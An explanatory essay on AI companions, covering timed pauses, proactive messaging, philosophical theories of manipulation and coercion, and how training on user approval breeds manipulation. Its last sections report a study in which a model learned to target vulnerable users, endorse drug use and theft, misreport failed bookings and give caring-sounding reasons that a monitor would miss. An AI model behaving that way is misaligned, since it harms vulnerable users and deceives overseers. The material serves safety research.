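Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 50 people to two groups of 25. One group used the adaptive agent, and the other used an agent with the same model but no added delay before its answers. Everyone read two short stories, one about career problems and one about a romantic relationship. They imagined themselves in each situation and talked to their agent about it for at least ten minutes. Participants then rated the agent on seven-point scales.

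| Measure | Career conversation | Relationship conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling listened to | Adaptive agent better (5.74 against 5.05) | No reliable difference |
| Affective trust (feeling that it cares) | Adaptive agent better (5.45 against 4.73) | No reliable difference |
| Cognitive trust (confidence in its competence) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Human-likeness, smoothness and interactivity | Adaptive agent better | Adaptive agent better |

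Surprisingly, the pauses made people feel more listened to when they discussed careers but had no clear effect when they discussed relationships. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a pause looks like careful thought, which people value most when they want practical advice as well as comfort. A simpler explanation may be that the agent chose the right strategy less often in the relationship conversations (81.4% of the time, against 90.7% in the career conversations). With only 25 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

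The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the pauses themselves. The adaptive agent's instructions also affected what it said, for example by telling it to rephrase a vague statement or guide the person's breathing. The researchers compared the two agents' replies with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning and detected no difference. But such measures mostly reflect the topic and could easily miss the difference between asking a question and making a suggestion.

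Not everyone liked the pauses. One participant wondered whether the system was malfunctioning, and another forgot what they were going to say next. All the participants were aged 18 to 34 and came from East Asian cultural backgrounds. The researchers note that silence can show respect or thoughtfulness in these cultures. People from other cultures may find the same pauses awkward.

### Whom the pauses serve

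People who used the adaptive agent also disclosed more. They took more turns and used more emotional words and first-person pronouns such as "I" and "my". Their messages were only slightly longer, averaging 19.9 words against 18.2, and the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. The counts of emotional words and pronouns were totals, so part of the increase may reflect longer conversations.

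Jiang and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may be one. If a pause gives the student time to admit that the real worry is the money their parents spent on fees, the companion can help with that worry. But the pause also gives the company a longer session and more personal information. The number of turns goes up whether or not the student benefits, so it doesn't measure the benefit. Researchers would have to ask the student later whether the conversation had helped, whether it had gone on longer than they wanted, and whether they regretted anything they had disclosed. The trial didn't follow participants after the end-of-session interviews.

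Pauses can also make advice more persuasive. One participant, who asked whether it was all right to check a partner's phone, found the agent's advice more convincing because it took longer to arrive. But the agent had only waited for a preset time. The "reflecting" message encouraged people to believe the agent had given the answer extra thought, which was a poor reason to trust it.

There may be some natural protection against this. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which slow responses increased trust in accurate advice and reduced trust in inaccurate advice. But that protection depends on whether people can tell that advice is accurate, which is much harder when the question is about a partner or a parent. Jiang and colleagues also warn that techniques that build trust can be used to manipulate people.

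A company that only wanted longer sessions might not include pauses. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with a follow-up question, which left no natural place to stop.

### Weighing silence against other actions

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes a more deliberate way of choosing silence. Its CompanionAgent would guide people through reflective conversations and practices such as meditation. It would choose between actions such as empathising, clarifying, guiding the person's breathing and staying silent by scoring each against a set of goals. Like the phone-based health programmes with a rule for sending nothing, it could choose not to act.

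The agent first estimates how far the conversation is from an acceptable level on several needs, such as care for the person, competence and staying within ethical limits. A large shortfall makes a need more urgent. It then scores each action as follows:

1. For each goal, it rates how well the action meets the relevant considerations, from 0 to 1, and takes the geometric mean of the ratings. One very low rating therefore pulls the result down sharply.
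2. It multiplies the result by 1 − *D* for each objection, where *D* is the strength of the objection from 0 to 1.
3. It multiplies by the weight of the goal, then adds up the results for all the goals.

In an example with invented numbers, suppose the student writes "give me a minute," and care is the only goal, with a weight of 1. Silence rates 0.9 for giving the student room and 0.4 for keeping them company, for a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A breathing exercise rates 0.3 and 0.8, for a mean of about 0.49. A minor objection of 0.1 to each option lowers each score by a tenth, to 0.54 and 0.44, so the agent stays silent. If the student had hinted at self-harm, the objection to silence might be 0.95, and the score for silence would fall to 0.03.

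Mikeda and Goertzel say that strong objections, especially about safety, act like a veto. Their formula doesn't guarantee this when there are several goals, because an objection lowers only the score for its own goal. A companion could still choose silence despite a safety objection if silence scored well enough on other goals, unless designers attached the objection to every goal.

The agent also makes a faster judgement, based on the most pressing need and with little deliberation. This judgement gets more weight in more urgent situations, so that someone in crisis doesn't have to wait for a long calculation.

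Mikeda and Goertzel report no test of CompanionAgent and describe their work as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system. They give no values for the weights, which would largely determine how often the agent stayed silent. In their worked example, a distressed student opens a session, and the agent considers silence but chooses to empathise and then guide the student's breathing. One practical advantage is that the agent would log silence as a chosen action, so a reviewer could tell it apart from a fault.

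### Deciding whether to make contact

Proactive contact is a message that the system sends without being asked. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines how developers control it, using the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants built on similar mechanisms. The researchers didn't run the software and couldn't inspect commercial products, so their findings describe how these projects are set up, not how often they send messages.

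The assistants needed a practical reason to message someone, while the companions could make contact for the sake of the relationship. GAIA, an assistant, acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks. Among the companions, Miru's instructions encourage the model to send a casual greeting when the user has been quiet for a long time or hasn't answered its last message, and N.E.K.O invites people to play small games. Feng and colleagues point out that a person can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but declining a "thinking of you" message may feel like a rebuff.

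The projects also differed in whether the program or the language model makes the final decision to contact the user. Miru's model can propose a message, but before delivering it, the program checks whether the user has recently been active. N.E.K.O's program pauses contact after the user says goodbye. In GAIA, a written instruction tells the model to end a mistaken background run without notifying the user, but no code enforces it. The add-on dylan-heartbeat sends the user's phone almost anything the model writes, unless the model outputs a specific marker for taking no action. A user who gets an unwanted message can't tell which of these arrangements produced it.

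#### What happens when the user says no

| System | Type | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O | Companion | The program waits longer before the next game invitation |
| Leon | Assistant | A model decides whether the reply was a refusal, and the program then makes similar suggestions less often |
| GAIA | Assistant | An instruction asks the model not to repeat the offer |
| Miru | Companion | The user's response goes into stored notes about the relationship |

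N.E.K.O's longer wait eventually ends, so someone who never wants to play will have to refuse again. Leon makes a lasting change, but it could misread a reply such as "maybe later." GAIA's rule works only while the model follows it.

Miru's approach is the most worrying, because the note may affect how the companion treats the person long afterwards, and Feng and colleagues found no code that shows the note to the person. If the student declined a chat because they were revising, and the system recorded this as growing distance, the student would have no chance to correct it.

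People who build their own companions seem more interested in having them make contact than in letting them hold back. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified a companion. Nine had one that could message them first, but only one described letting it decline a request or not respond.

#### A month with a proactive companion

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested a companion called Lita with nine colleagues for about a month on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Every three minutes, the system could generate a possible message for each person. A separate call to the language model then determined whether to send it, with instructions to hold it back when in doubt. Lita sent 441 of 57,038 possible messages, fewer than one in a hundred, but this was still roughly one a day for each person.

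Only 22.4% of these proactive messages received an answer within an hour, compared with 72.6% of Lita's replies to something a person had written. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since a person who has just written is already in a conversation, and people may have been working when a proactive message arrived. Still, rejecting more than 99% of candidate messages didn't guarantee that people would want to answer the rest. The study didn't compare different levels of restraint, so it can't show whether fewer messages would have been more welcome.

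### When silence is wrong

A long pause can harm a user in a crisis. Jiang and colleagues warn that someone with acute anxiety may take it as abandonment, and that a generic reply after a long wait could make things worse. When the system has low confidence in its answer, they recommend that it quickly send a simple acknowledgement and say honestly that it needs a moment.

Refusing to continue a conversation is even riskier. Anthropic allows some Claude models to end a conversation as a last resort, mainly when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. It directs Claude not to do this when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI describes ChatGPT responding to people in distress by offering crisis resources and helping them reach someone they trust.

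Rules against making contact can also fail in an emergency. A companion that stays quiet after every goodbye would do so even if a student had hinted at suicide before leaving. The student might not see a later message, so it is safer for the companion to ask about the danger and suggest someone to call while the student is still there.

Sometimes a system is silent because it hasn't detected a problem. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) found that two speech models became more likely to speak after a question or a silence, but not after a false statement. A companion with the same weakness might fail to correct a dangerous misunderstanding, and its silence could look like patient listening.

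Silence can also be a punishment, as when a partner refuses to talk until the other person apologises. It may hurt even when it comes from a machine. Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2004) that people left out of a virtual ball-tossing game felt less belonging and lower self-esteem, even when they believed a computer controlled the other players.

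Feng and colleagues don't report a companion that withholds replies as a penalty. But Miru's instructions describe a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, and the program adjusts its simulated moods as the absence grows. If those moods made its replies curt when the user returned, Miru would in effect be penalizing the user for having been away.

A companion that stays silent out of consideration should start talking again as soon as the person wants it to. If the student takes a week off and then writes again, the companion should answer as warmly as before, without asking for an apology or an explanation.

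## When does adapting to someone become manipulating them?

A companion that turned curt after a user's absence would be adapting to that user, and so would one that wrote more gently after a death in the user's family. Most people would resent the curtness and welcome the gentleness. The difference is hard to explain because both changes affect how users feel without giving them an argument.

### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion

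Suppose a user is thinking of skipping a physiotherapy appointment, and the companion tries to get them to go.

An AI companion could point out that the next free slot is six weeks away. This is persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate.

The app could instead put the appointment at the top of the morning's screen, next to a button for confirming it. This is what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that is meant to steer people without taking any option away.

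An AI companion would be manipulating a user if it lied that the clinic charges for missed appointments. Susser and colleagues count deception as a form of manipulation because planting a false belief is a way to steer people without their knowledge.

A companion that threatened to tell the user's sister a secret would be coercing the user, because it would be getting them to comply by threatening to make them worse off.

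Some nudges are also manipulative. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people make an informed choice. But they think a cafeteria that places healthy food at eye level may well be manipulating its customers, because the arrangement relies on a bias and works without their being aware of it. They add that a manipulative nudge can still be justified if it does enough good.

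Manipulation is the hardest of the four to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. No theory is generally accepted.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it if they tried. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and personal ones, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

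According to a 2017 newspaper report, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements. An AI companion has less need to detect its users' feelings, because they often tell it how they feel.

On this view, ordinary influence is acceptable because people can usually notice it and take it into account when they decide, which they can't do when the influence is hidden. AI researchers still use this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective hidden from them.

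The main difficulty with defining manipulation as hidden influence is that some manipulation is obvious. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, although she can see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the influence. Klenk replies that this makes manipulation depend on whether the target happens to notice it. It could also imply that victims are partly at fault for not noticing, and encourage governments to educate users when they should be regulating companies.

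### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulating people as trying to move one of three "levers" (their beliefs, desires or emotions) away from its ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter to the decision. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to whatever is most important in it.

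In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious about possible layoffs at work. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, he brings up the layoffs so that her anxiety will make her give in. He doesn't lie or hide any facts, but he makes an irrelevant worry strongly influence her decision.

Noggle judges influence by what the influencer believes is ideal, much as lying depends on what the speaker believes. On this view, a person who sincerely tries to move someone toward the right belief or feeling isn't manipulating them, even without using arguments. Noggle calls sincere influence without arguments "non-rational counselling" and gives the example of vividly describing starving children to someone who cares too little about them.

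Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant account of its kind. The account does not easily cover plain pressure, such as nagging, which can work without distorting anyone's beliefs or feelings. In 2025 Noggle broadened the theory to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against one's better judgement.

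### Indifference to reasons

Klenk examines why the influencer chose a particular method. An action is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

1. The influencer wants someone to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
2. The influencer disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this carelessness but later preferred "indifference". *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "careless" wrongly suggested manipulators are lazy, when many of them plan with great care.

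By this test, notifications from the meditation app Headspace aren't manipulative if the designers chose them to remind users why a pause might help, but are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to increase use of the app.

This definition covers much of ordinary life, including most selling and a lot of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because, on this view, something can be manipulative without being wrong.

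### Four marks for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four characteristics to look for, rather than settling on one definition, and explains why each is hard to establish.

The first is incentive, which a system has when changing something about a person would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by diagramming causes and effects. If a companion earns reward for the time a user spends with it, one path runs from its replies to the user's attachment, then to longer sessions and more reward. Because the path passes through attachment, the system has an incentive to increase that attachment. It may never learn to act on that incentive, for instance because it had too little training.

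The second mark of manipulation is intent, which separates a regular pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, but they do not claim that the system has a mind.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of this is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because they may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the question suggests.

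By one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. But people's moods and tastes change anyway, so researchers have to estimate how they would have changed without the system. They then have to decide which changes are bad, which involves values as well as measurement.

### The accounts applied to four cases

Consider four things a companion might do:

- After a user's mother dies, it drops its jokes and adopts a softer tone.
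- A user wants to keep a medical appointment but tends to cancel when feeling low. The companion waits for a low mood and then sends encouragement.
- It infers that a user is lonely late on a Sunday night, and offers the paid subscription at that moment.
- When a user says goodnight, it replies that it can't stay close to someone who keeps leaving.

The verdicts below are inferences from the definitions, since the philosophers were writing about other examples. "Sender" means whoever or whatever chose the message.

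| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Indifference (Klenk) | Four marks (Carroll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softer tone in grief | No, unless it exploits the grief | No | Depends on why the sender chose it | Perhaps an incentive, but little sign of harm |
| Encouragement in a low mood | Possibly, if the timing is hidden | No, if the sender thinks going is right for the user | Yes, unless the sender cares about showing a reason to go | Covert timing, probable benefit |
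| Subscription offer timed to loneliness | Yes | Yes, unless the sender sincerely thinks loneliness is a good reason to buy | Yes, if the sender chose it only because it sells | Incentive and covertness, probably harm |
| Affection conditional on staying | No, if the user sees the pressure | Yes | Yes | Incentive, little covertness, closer to coercion |

On Klenk's account, the softer tone could be manipulative even though it seems harmless and a user who wondered about it would understand it at once. It depends on why the company chose that tone. Suppose one company chose it because it suits someone in mourning, and another because bereaved users who receive it stay online longer. Only the second would be manipulating people, but the two replies might be identical, so a transcript alone can't show whether a reply is manipulative.

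The accounts disagree most about the encouragement. Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. The timing is hidden, which suggests manipulation, but the message counteracts the low mood, which suggests the opposite. If the user had asked for help on bad mornings, little would be hidden. For Noggle, the message is counselling because it brings the user's desires back into line with what they already think they should do. Klenk would look at how the sender chose the wording. "Last week you said the exercises were helping" gives the user a reason to go, while "You've got this!" does not. If the sender picked the second message only because it raises attendance, it is manipulative, although it may be justified.

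The accounts come closest to agreeing on the subscription offer. Like Jack's remark about the layoffs, it gives a passing feeling more weight in the decision than the sender thinks the feeling deserves. Noggle's exception for sincerity is awkward here, because it means that a marketing manager who honestly believed lonely people should buy more companionship wouldn't be manipulating anyone, though Noggle would allow other criticisms.

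Carroll and colleagues' diagrams show a further danger in that case. At first, the system only uses loneliness to decide when to make the offer. But if lonely people buy more, and the system's replies can affect how lonely they are, it also has an incentive to keep them lonely.

Conditional affection is the hardest case for the hidden-influence account, because the user can usually see the pressure. The purpose may still be hidden if the user doesn't know that the developer kept the line because it lengthens sessions. In Noggle's closest example, Hansel sulks so that Gretel will give his wishes extra weight when it is her turn to choose the restaurant. Similarly, the user gives the companion's supposed hurt extra weight against their own need for sleep.

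Noggle's account fits intuitions about these cases best, but it depends on the sender's beliefs, which outsiders can rarely discover. Klenk's is broader and easier to check. If a company chose a message because it raised sales in a trial, its records will show what the trial measured. Investigators could use Klenk's test to find suspicious practices, then use direction and harm to decide which matter.

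### Is conditional affection coercion?

If coercion is simply getting people to comply by threatening to make them worse off, whether a demand is coercive depends on what "worse off" means. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that most theories since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay judge this by comparing the person's situation after the demand with a baseline.

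Nozick identified threats by comparing a proposal's consequences with the normal course of events. A user who has received warm replies every night for months can expect them to continue. A colder companion would therefore leave that user worse off, so a message that makes that warmth conditional is a threat.

Harry Frankfurt objected that this baseline is unstable. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", roughly how things would stand without the proposer's involvement. A companion that merely withheld affection would then also be making a poorer offer. One that became insulting would leave the user worse off than having no companion, so the message would be a threat.

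Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he considers whether the proposal would leave people worse off than they ought to be. Nobody owes a stranger friendship, but a company that sells constant affection by the month may owe its customers something close to friendship. This baseline also explains why warning an abusive user that the conversation will end isn't coercive, since the user has no right to go on abusing the companion.

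Whether the bond is simulated makes little difference to whether a user can be coerced. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* lists Nozick's conditions for coercion, one of which is that the target believes the threatened consequence would leave them worse off. The belief can be false, which is why a robber with a toy gun still coerces people. Even a user who knows that the affection is simulated can lose a real source of comfort.

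The simulation raises more doubt about who is making the threat. Nozick also required that whoever makes a threat knows they are making it and intends the target to realise they are being threatened. It is unclear whether a language model can meet those conditions, but a company that wrote the line, or knowingly kept it, could.

Many philosophers call pressure coercion only when the alternative to complying is very bad. Susser and colleagues, following Allen Wood, use the word only when complying is the one rational choice left. By that standard, an app doesn't coerce most people, because they can close it and go to bed. But Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Code That Binds Us* that people who depend emotionally on an assistant may feel they have no acceptable alternative.

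For most users, conditional affection is better described as emotional blackmail than as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists emotional blackmail among common forms of manipulation. For someone who finds losing the companion's affection unbearable, it can amount to coercion. Klenk allows coercion to be a form of manipulation, so on that view the same message can be both.

### When a relationship changes what people want

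All these accounts become harder to apply when someone has used a companion for a long time. Noggle judged the appointment case by the user's own belief that they should go. After a year of daily conversation, another user may sincerely believe that an evening with the companion is better than one with friends. The companion may have helped form that belief, so the fact that it acts in line with the belief doesn't show that the user's judgement is intact.

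In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) discuss how an AI system should behave within a relationship that changes both what the user wants and how the user judges the system. Alignment usually means making AI systems act reliably on human goals or values, and much research assumes those goals are stable and formed before the person meets the system. Socioaffective alignment does not rely on that assumption.

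They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape people's preferences and perceptions. This earns the system short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harms people's lasting wellbeing. They think it may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because people can at least recognise and resist an outside attacker. They describe three dilemmas, each connected to a basic psychological need.

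A user's present and lasting wellbeing can conflict when the need for competence is involved. A user who dreads phone calls may want the companion to write a text message every time. This brings immediate relief, but the user gets no practice at making calls. Someone has to decide how much discomfort now is worth a benefit later, and the user might answer that differently now than in the future.

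People are more willing to take advice from someone they feel close to, so the relationship that makes a companion helpful also increases its influence, which raises concerns about the user's autonomy. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes in preference are difficult to separate from changes caused by undue influence. They want systems to help users recognise patterns in the relationship that the users wouldn't endorse on reflection.

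Carroll and colleagues suggest a practical version of this for social media. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. A companion could do the same. The first answer is useful because people give it before any further influence, which might shape their later answer. But people can also change their minds for good reasons, so the first answer shouldn't always take priority.

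The last dilemma is between companionship from AI and relationships with people. A companion may ease loneliness and meet some of a person's need to belong, but it may also make compromise and disagreement with other people harder to tolerate. Loneliness often comes before strong attachment to AI, so a lonely person could enter a cycle of relying more on the companion and less on people.

Kirk and colleagues offer no formula for settling these conflicts.

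### Four values for the relationship

Manzini and colleagues propose a minimum standard for relationships between people and AI assistants, based on four values they find in good human relationships. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) sets out the same four.

- Benefit means that the relationship does the person some good. If its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it.
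- Flourishing concerns personal growth over a longer period, including becoming someone who can live well with others.
- Autonomy means acting on motives that are one's own. When consent is needed, the person must be able to give it, must give it voluntarily and must know the relevant facts.
- Care is a commitment to meeting another's needs. It requires particular attention to the imbalance of power between the one who gives care and the one who receives it.

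A companion can conflict with these values without meeting the definitions of manipulation. Suppose a user asks a companion to agree with everything they say. The companion would hide nothing by complying, but it would give the user little chance to reconsider a mistake. Manzini and colleagues would object on grounds of flourishing. They don't think everyone must use an assistant for self-improvement, but they want that help to be available to people who would like it.

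The subscription offer might pass the test of benefit if the paid version really made Sunday nights easier. It does worse on autonomy, because the user doesn't know why the offer appeared, and on care, because it uses their need to try to make a sale.

Human relationships are an imperfect guide. Manzini and colleagues assume that the assistants they discuss have no experiences, so an assistant can imitate concern without feeling it. They therefore apply the idea of care mainly to how developers treat users. They also point out that ordinary sanctions don't work on an assistant as they might on a manipulative friend, who may be hurt by someone's anger or fear losing their trust. Their account draws on Western ethics, and they caution that people in other cultures may judge these relationships differently.

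### Doesn't all care influence people unnoticed?

If manipulation is any influence that goes unnoticed, many acts of kindness seem to count as manipulation, such as a nurse lowering their voice or a friend waiting for a good moment to raise a difficult subject.

Some philosophers accept something close to that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use it to calm insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. Others reserve the word for something worse. For Noggle, a nurse who calms a patient's needless panic isn't manipulating the patient, because the nurse is bringing the emotion closer to what it should be.

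Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every use of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a job candidate still isn't entitled to shove a rival out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a companion has to use some tone and send its messages at some time, but its developer is still responsible for timing a sales offer to reach users when they are lonely.

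One way to tell adaptation from manipulation is to imagine the companion explaining its reasons to the user. "I'm writing more gently because your mother has just died" would probably bother nobody. "I'm offering you this now because you're lonely and more likely to pay" would embarrass the company and might well lose the sale. People can also agree to influence in advance, as when a user asks for encouragement on bad mornings.

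Disclosure alone doesn't prevent manipulation. The father's guilt trip works even though he does it openly, and a companion could admit that it turns cold to keep people online. Users also need to be able to refuse without a penalty.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate anyone?

On Noggle's original account, an act is manipulative only if someone intends to lead another person astray. A language model may have no such intention, and its engineers may never have imagined the message it sends. So it seems that nobody has manipulated the user.

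There are several ways to avoid this conclusion. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that even human manipulators needn't intend to mislead. They need only aim to get their way, perhaps without being aware of that aim, and be reckless about how they do it. Others say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or blame designers for taking too little care to prevent it.

Indifference doesn't require a plan to deceive, so Klenk's account seems to cover machines. But Klenk doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons at all, which could make almost all their influence manipulative. The argument rests partly on the claim that most AI systems couldn't understand causes, which is less convincing for current language models. They can discuss a person's reasons in detail, though this doesn't prove that they chose their words to reveal those reasons.

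Carroll and colleagues' version of intent is easier to test because it concerns behaviour. Suppose a companion trained on simulated users makes its sales offers when they are lonely. Researchers could retrain it on simulated users who are more likely to buy when bored instead. If the companion then makes its offers to bored users, the timing depends on what produces sales. This wouldn't show that the system has a mind or deserves blame.

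Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for safety even when a system behaves in ways they didn't foresee. If a company learns that its companion makes affection conditional and keeps the behaviour because it makes sessions longer, there is little doubt that the company intends it.

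## Why can training for user approval produce manipulation?

A companion can learn to flatter a user who needs a warning, even if no one at the company wrote or wanted such replies. Training for approval makes high-scoring replies more likely, whether they scored well because they gave the user a good reason or because they exploited a weakness. Klenk tests for manipulation by looking for this indifference to whether the user is given good reasons.

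Invented numbers can illustrate how training for user approval could produce manipulation. Suppose that 2% of a companion's users are gameable, meaning that harmful replies can lead them to give positive feedback, and that the other 98% prefer honesty.

| How the companion replies | Score from ordinary users | Score from gameable users | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly to everyone | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.692 |
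| With flattery to everyone | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.313 |
| With flattery to gameable users only | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.705 |

Targeting, which means flattering only the users who are gameable, scores highest. Flattering everyone would score better than honesty only if more than 38% of users were gameable, but targeting scores better than honesty however rare they are, as long as the system can identify them. The change would also be hard to notice, because average approval rises by only 0.013 and a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two bad ones.

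However, targeting produces a net gain only if the companion wrongly flatters fewer than about 3% of ordinary users. Flattering a gameable user gains 0.65, flattering an ordinary one loses 0.4, and there are 49 ordinary users for every gameable one.

### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether training would produce such a strategy. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the test conversations.

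In each round, the model held a new batch of conversations with simulated users, played by a second language model that rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then adjusted the model toward the approved replies and away from the disapproved ones. The next round started with the adjusted model. The researchers adapted Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single replies marked good or bad. It therefore suits the data that companies collect from feedback buttons, where users don't compare two answers to the same message.

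They used four settings, and at first every simulated user was gameable.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A problem such as drinking, gambling or theft, and a wish for approval | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket or table, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
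| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

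### How the model found vulnerable users

Few real populations consist entirely of gameable people, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable and other users. The model received notes about each user, much like a companion's stored memory. Notes on gameable users included traits suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still advising everyone else appropriately.

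A model can learn to target gameable users even when its notes don't mention gullibility. In a further test with equal numbers of gameable and ordinary users, the notes on the two groups differed only in favourite colour. Gameable users had a lucky red armband or a red stethoscope cover, for example, while the others preferred blue. The model learned to target the people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. Deleting every note about vulnerability might therefore do little to protect users, because any detail that happens to be more common among gameable users can serve as the cue.

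When the researchers removed all the differences between users that were visible at the start, the model had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary users. With the invented scores above, behaving this way would still raise the model's overall score if half of all users were gameable, as in this test, but would lower it heavily if only 2% were. The researchers expect the model's error rates to change with the mix of users. Even so, the comparison suggests that stored memory matters because the model can use it to identify a gameable user before risking a bad rating from anyone else.

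### Harm presented as help

Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write its reasons on a scratchpad before each reply. One user, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, wondered whether a small dose would get him through the week. His notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. The model wrote that he needed the drug to keep his job, that it had a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful, and that it should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy." It then told him to take the dose. When the researchers changed only his character traits, so that he seemed willing to examine what addiction had done to his family, the model warned him about relapsing.

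Nearly all the harmful replies came with reasons of this kind, which appealed to the user's good and rarely stated a harmful aim. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), after the human habit of building a case for something one already wants to do. They hadn't trained the model on its written reasons, so the distortion had spread to them from the replies.

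This doesn't prove that the model was planning to manipulate anyone. A model's written reasons may not reflect how it arrived at its answer, and the scratchpad instructions strongly pushed it to examine its motives. But the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch manipulation by searching for bad intentions, since a monitor reading these notes would mostly have found concern for the user. It also complicates Noggle's exception for sincere influence, because training can produce the appearance of sincerity along with the harmful advice.

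### Why tests and safeguards failed

The researchers tested their trained models for toxic language and gave them two standard tests of sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests a wrong one. The other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user likes it. The scores were often about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference at all. A quiz question contains none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so a model that targets a few people can pass.

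Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it did improve the test scores. A developer who used this remedy could end up with a model that looked safer but still encouraged vulnerable people to gamble.

Williams and colleagues had more success with a filter. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations that seemed harmful before the companion could learn from them. They tried four versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples. The filters often helped, but none was clearly best.

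In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer people away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about their plans. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions included a warning that users couldn't see the errors. The subtler tactic is arguably worse, because travellers who are falsely told they have a ticket eventually find out, while those who are talked out of a trip may never learn that the doubts were unrelated to its merits.

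In therapy talk, the filter did remove the worst conversations. The model learned harmful behaviour anyway from the borderline cases that passed.

### What later experiments changed

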